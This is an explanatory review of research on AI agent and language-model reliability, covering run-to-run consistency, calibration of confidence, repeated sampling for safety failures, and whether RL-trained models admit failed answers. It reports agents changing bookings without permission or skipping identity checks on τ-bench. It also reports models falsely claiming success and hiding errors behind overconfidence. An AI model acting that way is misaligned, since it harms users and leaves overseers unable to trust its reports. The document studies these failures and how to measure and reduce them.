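The overall index is the average of the scores for consistency, robustness (the middle three rows) and predictability (the last row). Accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of releases, while the index rose only slightly. The index improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

The agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but varied the order. Their use of time and computing power also varied, especially on GAIA. Rephrasing the prompts hurt most of the newest models only a little on τ-bench but hurt several of them markedly on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench leaves few valid sequences of actions, so a slight misreading does limited damage, whereas on GAIA it can lead an agent to a different web search. An agent that seems robust to rewording in a narrow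 application may still be sensitive to it in an open-ended one.

Newer models, particularly Claude models, gave confidence ratings closer to their actual success rates. On GAIA, Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that consistently rated itself too low. On τ-bench, models remained severely overconfident even after the faulty tasks were discarded. Discarding them had improved the ratings, because an agent looks overconfident when the answer key marks its correct solution wrong. Predicting which particular tasks had failed was harder. On τ-bench, users could have raised accuracy somewhat by rejecting low-confidence results from Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.7, but most other models' ratings were no better than chance at identifying failures. On GAIA, models' ability to identify their failures stagnated or got worse over time.

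Larger models scored higher on the overall index, but smaller ones were often as consistent or more so. Rabanser and colleagues attribute this to the larger models' wider choice of solution paths. Part of the difference may also come from the outcome consistency measure, which counts repeated failure as much as repeated success. Rabanser and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why some models were more consistent on GAIA's harder tasks.

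Reasoning models were generally more reliable than other models, but their lead in reliability was smaller than their lead in accuracy, and they were not significantly more consistent on τ-bench. These comparisons are between different models, so they do not isolate the effect of reasoning or of the training behind it. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers deliberately trained for calibration and safety, which improved most, but developers do not publish enough about their training to confirm this.

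### How much the index can show

The choice of index affects the conclusion. The index defines predictability as 1 minus the average squared gap between the agent's confidence and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). If an agent improves from 20% to 60% accuracy and always states its exact average success rate as its confidence, its predictability score falls from 0.84 to 0.76, even though its confidence is perfectly calibrated throughout. The lowest possible outcome consistency also falls, from 0.36 to 0.04. The index could therefore stay flat on a hard benchmark while an agent improves in every way its users care about. Above 50% accuracy, however, better accuracy alone tends to raise both scores.

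Robustness makes up another third of the index and was already close to its maximum for many models. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists robustness scores of 0.95 and 0.97 on the two benchmarks, so perfect robustness would add less than 0.02 to the overall index on either one. The same page lists a consistency score of 0.61 on the benchmark where GPT-5.5 was 62.8% accurate and 0.84 on the one where it was 79.5% accurate. The separate trends in consistency and confidence are therefore more informative than an overall trend.

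Temperature is a more serious problem for comparisons over time. Rabanser and colleagues set it to zero where they could and kept the default settings for reasoning models, which do not let users change it. The models from early 2024 could run at zero, but newer ones such as Claude Opus 4.7 could not. Newer models may therefore have had an extra source of variation, which could hide a real gain in consistency or a benefit of reasoning. The researchers warn instead that agents that need a higher temperature to reach their best accuracy would be less consistent in practice than in these tests.

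With five runs per task, the measured differences in outcome consistency are on average a fifth smaller than the true ones, as the formula for the bias implies. The τ-bench scores are also noisy because they cover only 26 tasks. If one task goes from five successes to three, outcome consistency on the benchmark drops by 0.037. Each benchmark also used a single agent program to run the models, and a program that checks its work or retries failed steps could give different results.

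*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) compares repeated runs task by task, because pass^k summarises a whole benchmark and does not show which tasks became more or less dependable. A company replacing one model with another needs this comparison, since the average could stay the same even if a task that used to work every time no longer does.

Despite these problems, the finding that agents remain inconsistent is well supported. All 15 models solved some tasks in some runs but not in others, and Li's results show the same inconsistency in a deployed system. The claim that reliability hardly improved over 24 months has weaker support, because it depends on the index and on comparisons at unequal settings. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation*, the researchers' public dashboard, repeats the paper's conclusions and adds that an agent's scores can differ widely between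 the two benchmarks. The trend may therefore not hold for other kinds of work.

### Whether better models make the problem disappear

Models that are not always right can differ widely in consistency even when their accuracy is nearly equal, as GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 did on simulated business tasks. Rabanser and colleagues discuss the objection that reliability needs no separate measurement because a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable. They accept this for a model that is always right, since it cannot vary between success and failure, but they reply that agents are far from that point and that evaluators keep designing harder tasks.

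Easy questions are a better test of the objection, because current models can answer nearly all of them. *Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly and colleagues, tested 12 models, some leading and others faster and cheaper, on families of related elementary prompts. The models solved between 98.5% and 100% of the families when each prompt needed only one correct answer in four attempts. When all four attempts at every prompt in a family had to be correct, they solved between 18.6% and 92.4%, so a model's ability to answer a question is a poor guide to how reliably it will do so.

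*An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest. The model failed the remaining 7.6% of families, about one in thirteen, and a single wrong answer among 16 is enough to fail a family. Rojas describes the 7.6% as about one easy question in thirteen, so the best models are closer to dependable on simple questions than that description suggests. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text and symbols. The objection may prove right for simple text questions sooner than for images. The exam does not test agents, whose errors can accumulate over many steps.

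### Unsafe answers as a rate

Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because average success does not measure how much harm the failures cause. They had GPT-4o check the τ-bench conversations for violations such as changing a booking without permission or skipping an identity check. The newest models had far fewer violations than older ones. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, and severe violations were rare. But rare violations are hard to measure with five runs per task, and most safety benchmarks use only one answer per prompt.

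*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) treats each answer as a trial that fails with a fixed probability for a given model, prompt and temperature. The prompts came from AIR-BENCH 2024, a safety benchmark organised by categories of risk. Broadwater first tested a small model, Gemma 3N E4B, sampling 100 answers to each prompt at each of three temperatures. The model failed 5.5% of the time at temperature zero, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. Failures included harmful answers, compliance with requests that the model should have refused, and incoherent text, so not every failure was dangerous.

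The main experiment compared GPT-4o and three open-weight models on about 225 other prompts. A shallow test used three answers per prompt at temperature zero, and a deeper one used 100 at temperature zero, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. In the shallow test, 81.7% of model-prompt pairs produced no failure. Three models failed in about 7% to 11% of answers, and the fourth in 31.9%.

A few safe answers to a prompt are weak evidence that the model will always answer it safely. A prompt that gets an unsafe answer 5% of the time will often get only safe answers in a small sample.

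| Answers tested | Chance that all are safe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 86% |
| 20 | 36% |
| 100 | 0.6% |

If a model answers a prompt unsafely 5% of the time, it will give about 50 unsafe answers when users send that prompt 1,000 times. A few test runs can easily miss a failure rate this low. If all three answers in a test are safe, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 63%. If all 100 answers are safe, the upper limit falls to about 3%.

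Broadwater found that estimates for most prompts settled after about 20 to 50 answers. Some models with similar benchmark scores had failure rates that differed by up to a factor of two, and these models ranked differently on the two measures. The scoring may explain part of this, because the benchmark score gives half marks for some answers and summarises each prompt, while the failure rate counts individual answers.

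Broadwater also concludes that shallow tests systematically underestimate the risk. This is true of the share of prompts with at least one observed failure, which grows with the number of answers sampled per prompt. It does not follow for the average failure rate if trials are independent, because the first answer to a prompt is then as likely to fail as the hundredth, and one answer to each of many prompts estimates the average without bias. In the Gemma experiment, the estimated rate started near zero and rose as the sample grew. If the trials were independent, this rise was due to chance and is not evidence of a general bias.

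The average rate also does not show whether failures are random. A rate of 5.5% at temperature zero could mean that every prompt fails occasionally, or that 5.5% of the prompts fail every time. Testing each prompt once would reveal the second kind of failure. Broadwater reports that some prompts got both refusals and compliance under identical settings, but not how many, so the share of failures that are random is unknown. Developers would need the failure rate for each prompt to distinguish requests the model never refuses from those it refuses only most of the time.

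### Admitting failure after different training runs

A failed answer does less damage if the model admits that it failed. Pan and colleagues count it as reliable behaviour when a system detects that its reasoning is incomplete and passes the case to a person. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models still admit failure after reinforcement learning in which the reward does not depend on doing so. They compared repeated runs of the same training recipe.

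Their main task, Countdown, gives a model four numbers and a target. The model has to write an expression that uses each number exactly once and equals the target. The researchers first used supervised fine-tuning to teach a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to report failed attempts. They then trained it with GRPO for 300 steps, with a reward for solving the problem and no KL penalty. They repeated the GRPO stage 20 times with different random seeds and measured how many of its completed wrong answers each resulting model reported as failures.

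| Model | Runs | Failures admitted | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20 | 26% to 90% | 34% to 49% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 20 | 7% to 90% | 38% to 49% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 8 | 6% to 63% | 30% to 62% |

For the smaller Qwen model, the standard deviation of the admission rate was 3.9 times that of the solve rate. If the rates are roughly normally distributed, two runs of the same recipe differ on average by about 21 points in admission rate and 5 points in solve rate. With this much variation, one run of each is not enough to compare two training methods.

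The 32-billion-parameter model was not trained on a reporting format beforehand but was asked in its prompt to report failures, so the extra fine-tuning alone is unlikely to have caused the variation. However, the solve rate also varied more in this experiment, and the automatic detector missed many admissions. When human readers judged the outputs without knowing which run they came from, admission rates ranged from 17% to 100%. Smaller experiments with Gemma and Phi models did not show such a large spread, so the effect is not universal.

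Very small differences during training could change the admission rate. Six versions of a training run used the same seed and data and differed only in how the software divided each batch for processing, which altered the order of additions and hence the rounding. Their admission rates ranged from 19% to 85%, while their solve rates stayed between 33% and 46%. Five exact repeats of one version gave identical results. Runs could also diverge late. In the most extreme of eight tests, ten runs continued from the same model saved at step 150, with only their later random samples differing, and ended with admission rates from 11% to 88%.

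The likely reason is that the reward does not determine this behaviour. A wrong answer gets no reward whether or not the model admits the failure, so random changes can build up with nothing to reverse them. An experiment with a harmless phrase supports this explanation. When the training examples sometimes included "Thanks for the question" without any rule for its use, the phrase's frequency after reinforcement learning ranged from 0% to 90% across runs. When a marker in the prompt determined whether to use the phrase, 19 of 20 models still followed the rule perfectly after reinforcement learning.

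GRPO may also discourage admissions directly. When other answers in the group are right, it lowers the probability of every token in a wrong answer, including the tokens that admit the failure. In three pairs of runs, shielding those tokens from this penalty raised the admission rate by 19 points on average. But removing the negative signal entirely did not eliminate the variation between runs, so the signal may affect the average admission rate without explaining why runs differ.

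To reduce the spread, Feng and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the starting model, applied only to wrong answers in the correct format. Across 20 runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the standard deviation of the admission rate fell from 0.189 to 0.089, while the average barely changed. Part of this fall occurred because the penalty also lowered the solve rate, and models that have learned less have had less chance to diverge. But the standard deviation was still 36% lower than in earlier, equally accurate checkpoints of the ordinary runs. On a second task, finding the shortest path, the penalty cut the variation by about 70% but lowered the solve rate by about 8 points.

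Applying the penalty only around the point where an admission could begin did not detectably reduce the variation, but applying it to the reasoning in failed answers did. Training also has to change this reasoning for the model to solve more problems, which may explain why the penalty hurts performance.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, the penalty did not have this drawback. Over 19 pairs of runs, the standard deviation fell from 0.281 to 0.090 and the solve rate rose by 6.9 points. False claims of success fell from 27% to 14% of the completed failures, and answers that ended without comment fell from 21% to 2%. These results come from one model on one arithmetic task, so they do not establish that the drawback disappears with size. The penalty also preserves the starting model's behaviour, including any tendency not to admit failure. Rewarding admissions directly would be a simpler way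 to make them more common, provided that the model still produces some to reward.

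## Whether a model's confidence still signals its errors after post-training

A model's confidence can indicate errors that its output doesn't mention. If wrong answers have low confidence, an application can send low-confidence answers to a person and accept the rest. Post-training could make this signal unreliable by raising confidence more than accuracy, or by making confidence equally high for right and wrong answers.

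### Measures of confidence

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of its answers with 80% confidence are correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving more weight to fuller bins:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. The Brier score works answer by answer:

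Brier = (1/N) Σ (qᵢ − cᵢ)²

where qᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and cᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better for both. A third measure, AUROC, looks only at the ranking. It is the probability that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means that confidence does not help to find errors.

Suppose a model gets six of ten questions right. It is 90% confident in five answers, of which four are right, and 60% confident in the other five, of which two are right. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.1 in the first group and 0.2 in the second, so the ECE is their average, 0.15. The table shows how other confidence levels would score on the same ten answers.

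| Confidence in the two groups | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.392 | 0.50 |

A model that always reports 60% has a perfect ECE but gives no hint of which four answers are wrong.

Researchers measure a model's confidence in three main ways. Token probability is the probability the model assigned to the tokens of its answer. Agreement is the share of repeated samples that give the most common answer. Stated confidence is a number or phrase the model generates when prompted to rate its certainty.

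These signals can differ for the same answer, since token probability after a chain of thought doesn't reflect the variation between chains. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested token probability in a 7-billion-parameter model trained with RLVR to answer questions from several paragraphs of text. The model's accuracy was 63%, and its token probabilities had an ECE of 0.36, about what a constant confidence of 99% would produce. But their AUROC was 0.72, so small differences between very high probabilities still helped to identify errors.

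### Token probability and stated confidence after post-training

OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) is the standard early evidence on calibration after post-training. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites it for the finding that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but that instruction tuning and RLHF damage calibration even when accuracy improves.

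Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found the same pattern in newer models. They compared base and post-trained versions of six open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on MMLU. These are the averages for token probability:

| Version and prompt | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.1% | 0.062 |
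| Post-trained, plain text | 71.8% | 0.193 |
| Post-trained, chat template | 72.9% | 0.220 |

The chat template accounts for only a small part of the increase in expected calibration error (ECE), so most of the increase comes from the changed weights. Post-trained models were also worse calibrated when the researchers asked them directly for their confidence.

The models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it appeared in the user's message. The average difference was 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on how the researchers asked. They therefore suggest presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking for a confidence rating, which lowered ECE. However, they asked about all four options for each question, three of which are always wrong. Anything that lowers confidence in general will tend to lower ECE in such a test, even if the model gets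 no better at recognising its errors.

Post-training does not always have this effect. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found lower ECE and higher AUROC in post-trained Qwen3 models than in their base versions, at every size and with all three methods it used. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, however, found higher ECE after post-training in two Qwen3 models. Differences in the questions, the prompts or which answers were counted could explain the conflict, so a result from one test set-up may not apply to another. Rabanser and colleagues also found that stated confidence has become better calibrated in newer agents.

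Developers can correct some overconfidence after post-training. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) uses a base model to adjust a post-trained model's confidence, without needing labelled answers. With a 12-billion-parameter base model, this reduced GPT-4o's ECE from 21.2% to 7.0%. A correction that applies one increasing function to every confidence value improves calibration but doesn't separate right from wrong answers any better, because it leaves their ranking unchanged, as in the step from the first row of the ten-answer table to the second.

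### When every sample gives the same wrong answer

Agreement between repeated answers reveals errors only if wrong answers vary more than right ones. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use this difference to find wrong answers that change with the random seed, which they call confabulations. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model may name the right protein variant in one run and a wrong one in the next.

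The method samples ten answers and groups those with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. Semantic entropy is the formula for per-token entropy applied to the probabilities of these groups instead of tokens.

If ten answers split five, three and two among three meanings, their semantic entropy is 1.03. It is 0 if all ten share one meaning, whether they are right or wrong. A simpler version estimates each meaning's probability from the share of answers that express it, so it also works when a provider does not reveal token probabilities.

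Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for an entropy that ignores meaning. All of these models had been through post-training, so disagreement between their answers still helped to detect errors afterwards. But Farquhar and colleagues state that the method does not help when a model is consistently wrong. This applies to the questions where RLVR had made the model settle on one wrong answer.

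Narrowing the output distribution can hide errors even if each question's most likely answer stays the same. Suppose two questions each have two possible answers, and the model's preferred answer has probability 0.6 on the first and 0.8 on the second. If training raises the odds to the tenth power, these probabilities become 0.983 and 0.999999. Ten samples will then all agree 84% of the time on the first question and almost always on the second. The exact probabilities still show which answer is less certain, but a count of ten samples usually does not.

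Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, report results that fit this account. They tested models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 22,267 factual questions and called an answer confident if its average token probability was at least 0.95. In a post-trained Mistral model, 68% of confident errors persisted under resampling at a temperature of 0.7, and 44% at a temperature of 1. They report that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 for base models and 0.51 for post-trained ones. Among confident answers from two post-trained models, agreement had AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.52, while the entropy of their token probabilities had AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.73.

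These results are consistent with the 0.79 that Farquhar and colleagues found across all answers, because selecting only confident answers removes most of the cases in which samples would disagree. The figures are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size, because one of the paper's tables shows accuracy falling after instruction tuning and another shows it rising.

Huang and colleagues also followed one Llama model through the public Tulu 3 recipe. The last column is calculated from their counts of right and wrong confident answers.

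| Stage | Confident answers, as a share of all | Wrong, as a share of confident answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.8% | 4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 14.4% | 8% |
| DPO | 24.1% | 12% |
| RLVR | 28.5% | 13% |

They emphasise that confident errors became 13.7 times as common, but part of that increase occurred because the model gave four times as many confident answers, most of them right. The share of confident answers that were wrong roughly tripled, and that figure matters more to someone who accepts every answer above a confidence threshold.

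*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why agreement among a base model's answers should be calibrated. If a model gave its preferred answer 70% of the time on a group of questions but was right on only 60% of them, lowering the probability of those answers would improve its predictions of the training text. Training should make this easy improvement if the model can predict from the question alone how its answers will be distributed. Reward-based training and DPO do not tend to correct overconfidence in this way, because they do not train the model to match the probabilities of a text.

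In more than 650 evaluations of models with up to 72 billion parameters, with 50 samples per question, nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, regardless of size. In one family, the version with supervised fine-tuning was better calibrated than the version that also had DPO. Supervised fine-tuning alone can therefore narrow a model's outputs with less damage to calibration.

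Chain-of-thought reasoning also made base models poorly calibrated, but in the opposite direction. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right even when it had only a weak plurality, so the base models were underconfident by this measure. Post-trained models with chain of thought were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on harder mathematics, so reasoning does not always shift confidence in the same direction.

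Long reasoning also makes semantic entropy harder to apply. *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (2025) tested it on reasoning models but grouped only the final answers, because methods that compare meanings typically fail on long chains. Two runs that reach the same wrong answer through incompatible arguments would then count as full agreement.

### Forecasts that miss a turning point

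In a forecast, confidence takes the form of a range of possible values. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, tested the base and post-trained versions of Llama-3.1 at 70 and 405 billion parameters. For each of 100 simulated epidemics, each model received 60 values from the growth phase and continued the series ten times, up to 210 steps ahead. In every simulation, a public health intervention later made cases fall. A control set contained 100 series with linear growth instead.

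They scored the forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold, such as "more than 1,000 cases" and "more than 1,001 cases". Lower scores are better. The table shows the results at 210 steps.

| Model size | Epidemics with at least ten times the error after post-training | Median ratio of errors | Control series with at least ten times the error |
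|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 41% | 1.2 | 0% |
| 405 billion | 63% | 34 | 0% |

At 70 billion parameters, post-training hardly changed the typical forecast but made many others far worse. At 405 billion, it made the typical forecast much worse too. At 16 steps, for either size, no epidemic forecast had ten times the error.

Merrill and colleagues warn that the comparison cannot isolate the effect of RLHF, because Meta's post-training also included instruction tuning, safety filtering and work on output formats, and Meta did not release the intermediate versions. The models also received bare numbers without a chat template, because base models do not reliably follow one. The result may therefore not hold for forecasts requested in the usual way, with a chat template.

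CRPS also measures more than calibration, since a forecast with the wrong centre can score badly. In a separate comparison of 28 models on a strategy game, the more capable models gave wider ranges, raising the upper end of their forecasts to follow past growth. A wide range of answers can therefore still miss the outcome.

### Rewards for accurate confidence

Ordinary RLVR doesn't reward a model for reporting doubt. If an answer is right with probability p, its expected reward is p regardless of the confidence the model states. Most benchmarks don't reward doubt either, because they give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. Even a guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining.

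Damani and colleagues subtract a Brier term from the reward. With c equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and stated confidence q,

R = c − (q − c)²

The expected reward works out as

E[R] = p² − (q − p)²

For any answer, the model earns the most on average by stating a confidence q equal to p, the answer's chance of being right. Its average reward is then p², which rises with p, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.09 on average if the model states 30%, and −0.40 if it states 100%.

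Not every scoring rule for confidence preserves the incentives both to answer correctly and to state confidence honestly. With a logarithmic penalty, a model that gives an answer with a 50% chance of being correct, and honestly states 50% confidence, has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19. It could get a reward of 0 by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. The Brier penalty avoids this problem because it never exceeds 1.

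The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so the model would often lack evidence. They then tested the model's stated confidence on HotpotQA and six other datasets.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other accuracy | Other ECE | Other AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
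| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR with Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

According to the abstract, ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration, but on HotpotQA it lowered expected calibration error (ECE), probably because accuracy rose while the model's stated confidence stayed near 100%. The trained model's ECE on both sets of questions is nearly the same as its error rate, as it would be if the model always stated 100% confidence. On the other datasets, where accuracy barely changed, ECE got worse.

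The Brier term made confidence informative with almost no loss of accuracy. Prompting alone did much less. Asking the ordinary RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence lowered ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier term still had an ECE of 0.09 when the researchers told it to skip that analysis. A separate network trained to predict the ordinary model's errors had an ECE of 0.07 on HotpotQA, but it requires running a second large model and did worse on the other datasets.

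Weighting each vote by the model's improved stated confidence also gave higher accuracy than counting votes equally. On unfamiliar datasets, however, the model's confidences in mutually exclusive answers still often added up to more than 100%.

Later work changes the target or the training objective. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) compares the Brier reward with one based on calibrated entropy, which trains a model to state a degree of uncertainty instead of predicting a single right-or-wrong result. Huang and colleagues limit how far DPO can widen the gap between preferred and rejected answers, and allow a smaller gap where the starting model is uncertain. In Mistral-7B, this reduced confident errors by 35% compared with standard DPO after eight passes through the training data, but by only 2% after one pass. The limit mainly prevents damage from prolonged training, and ECE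 was still 0.36 after ten passes.
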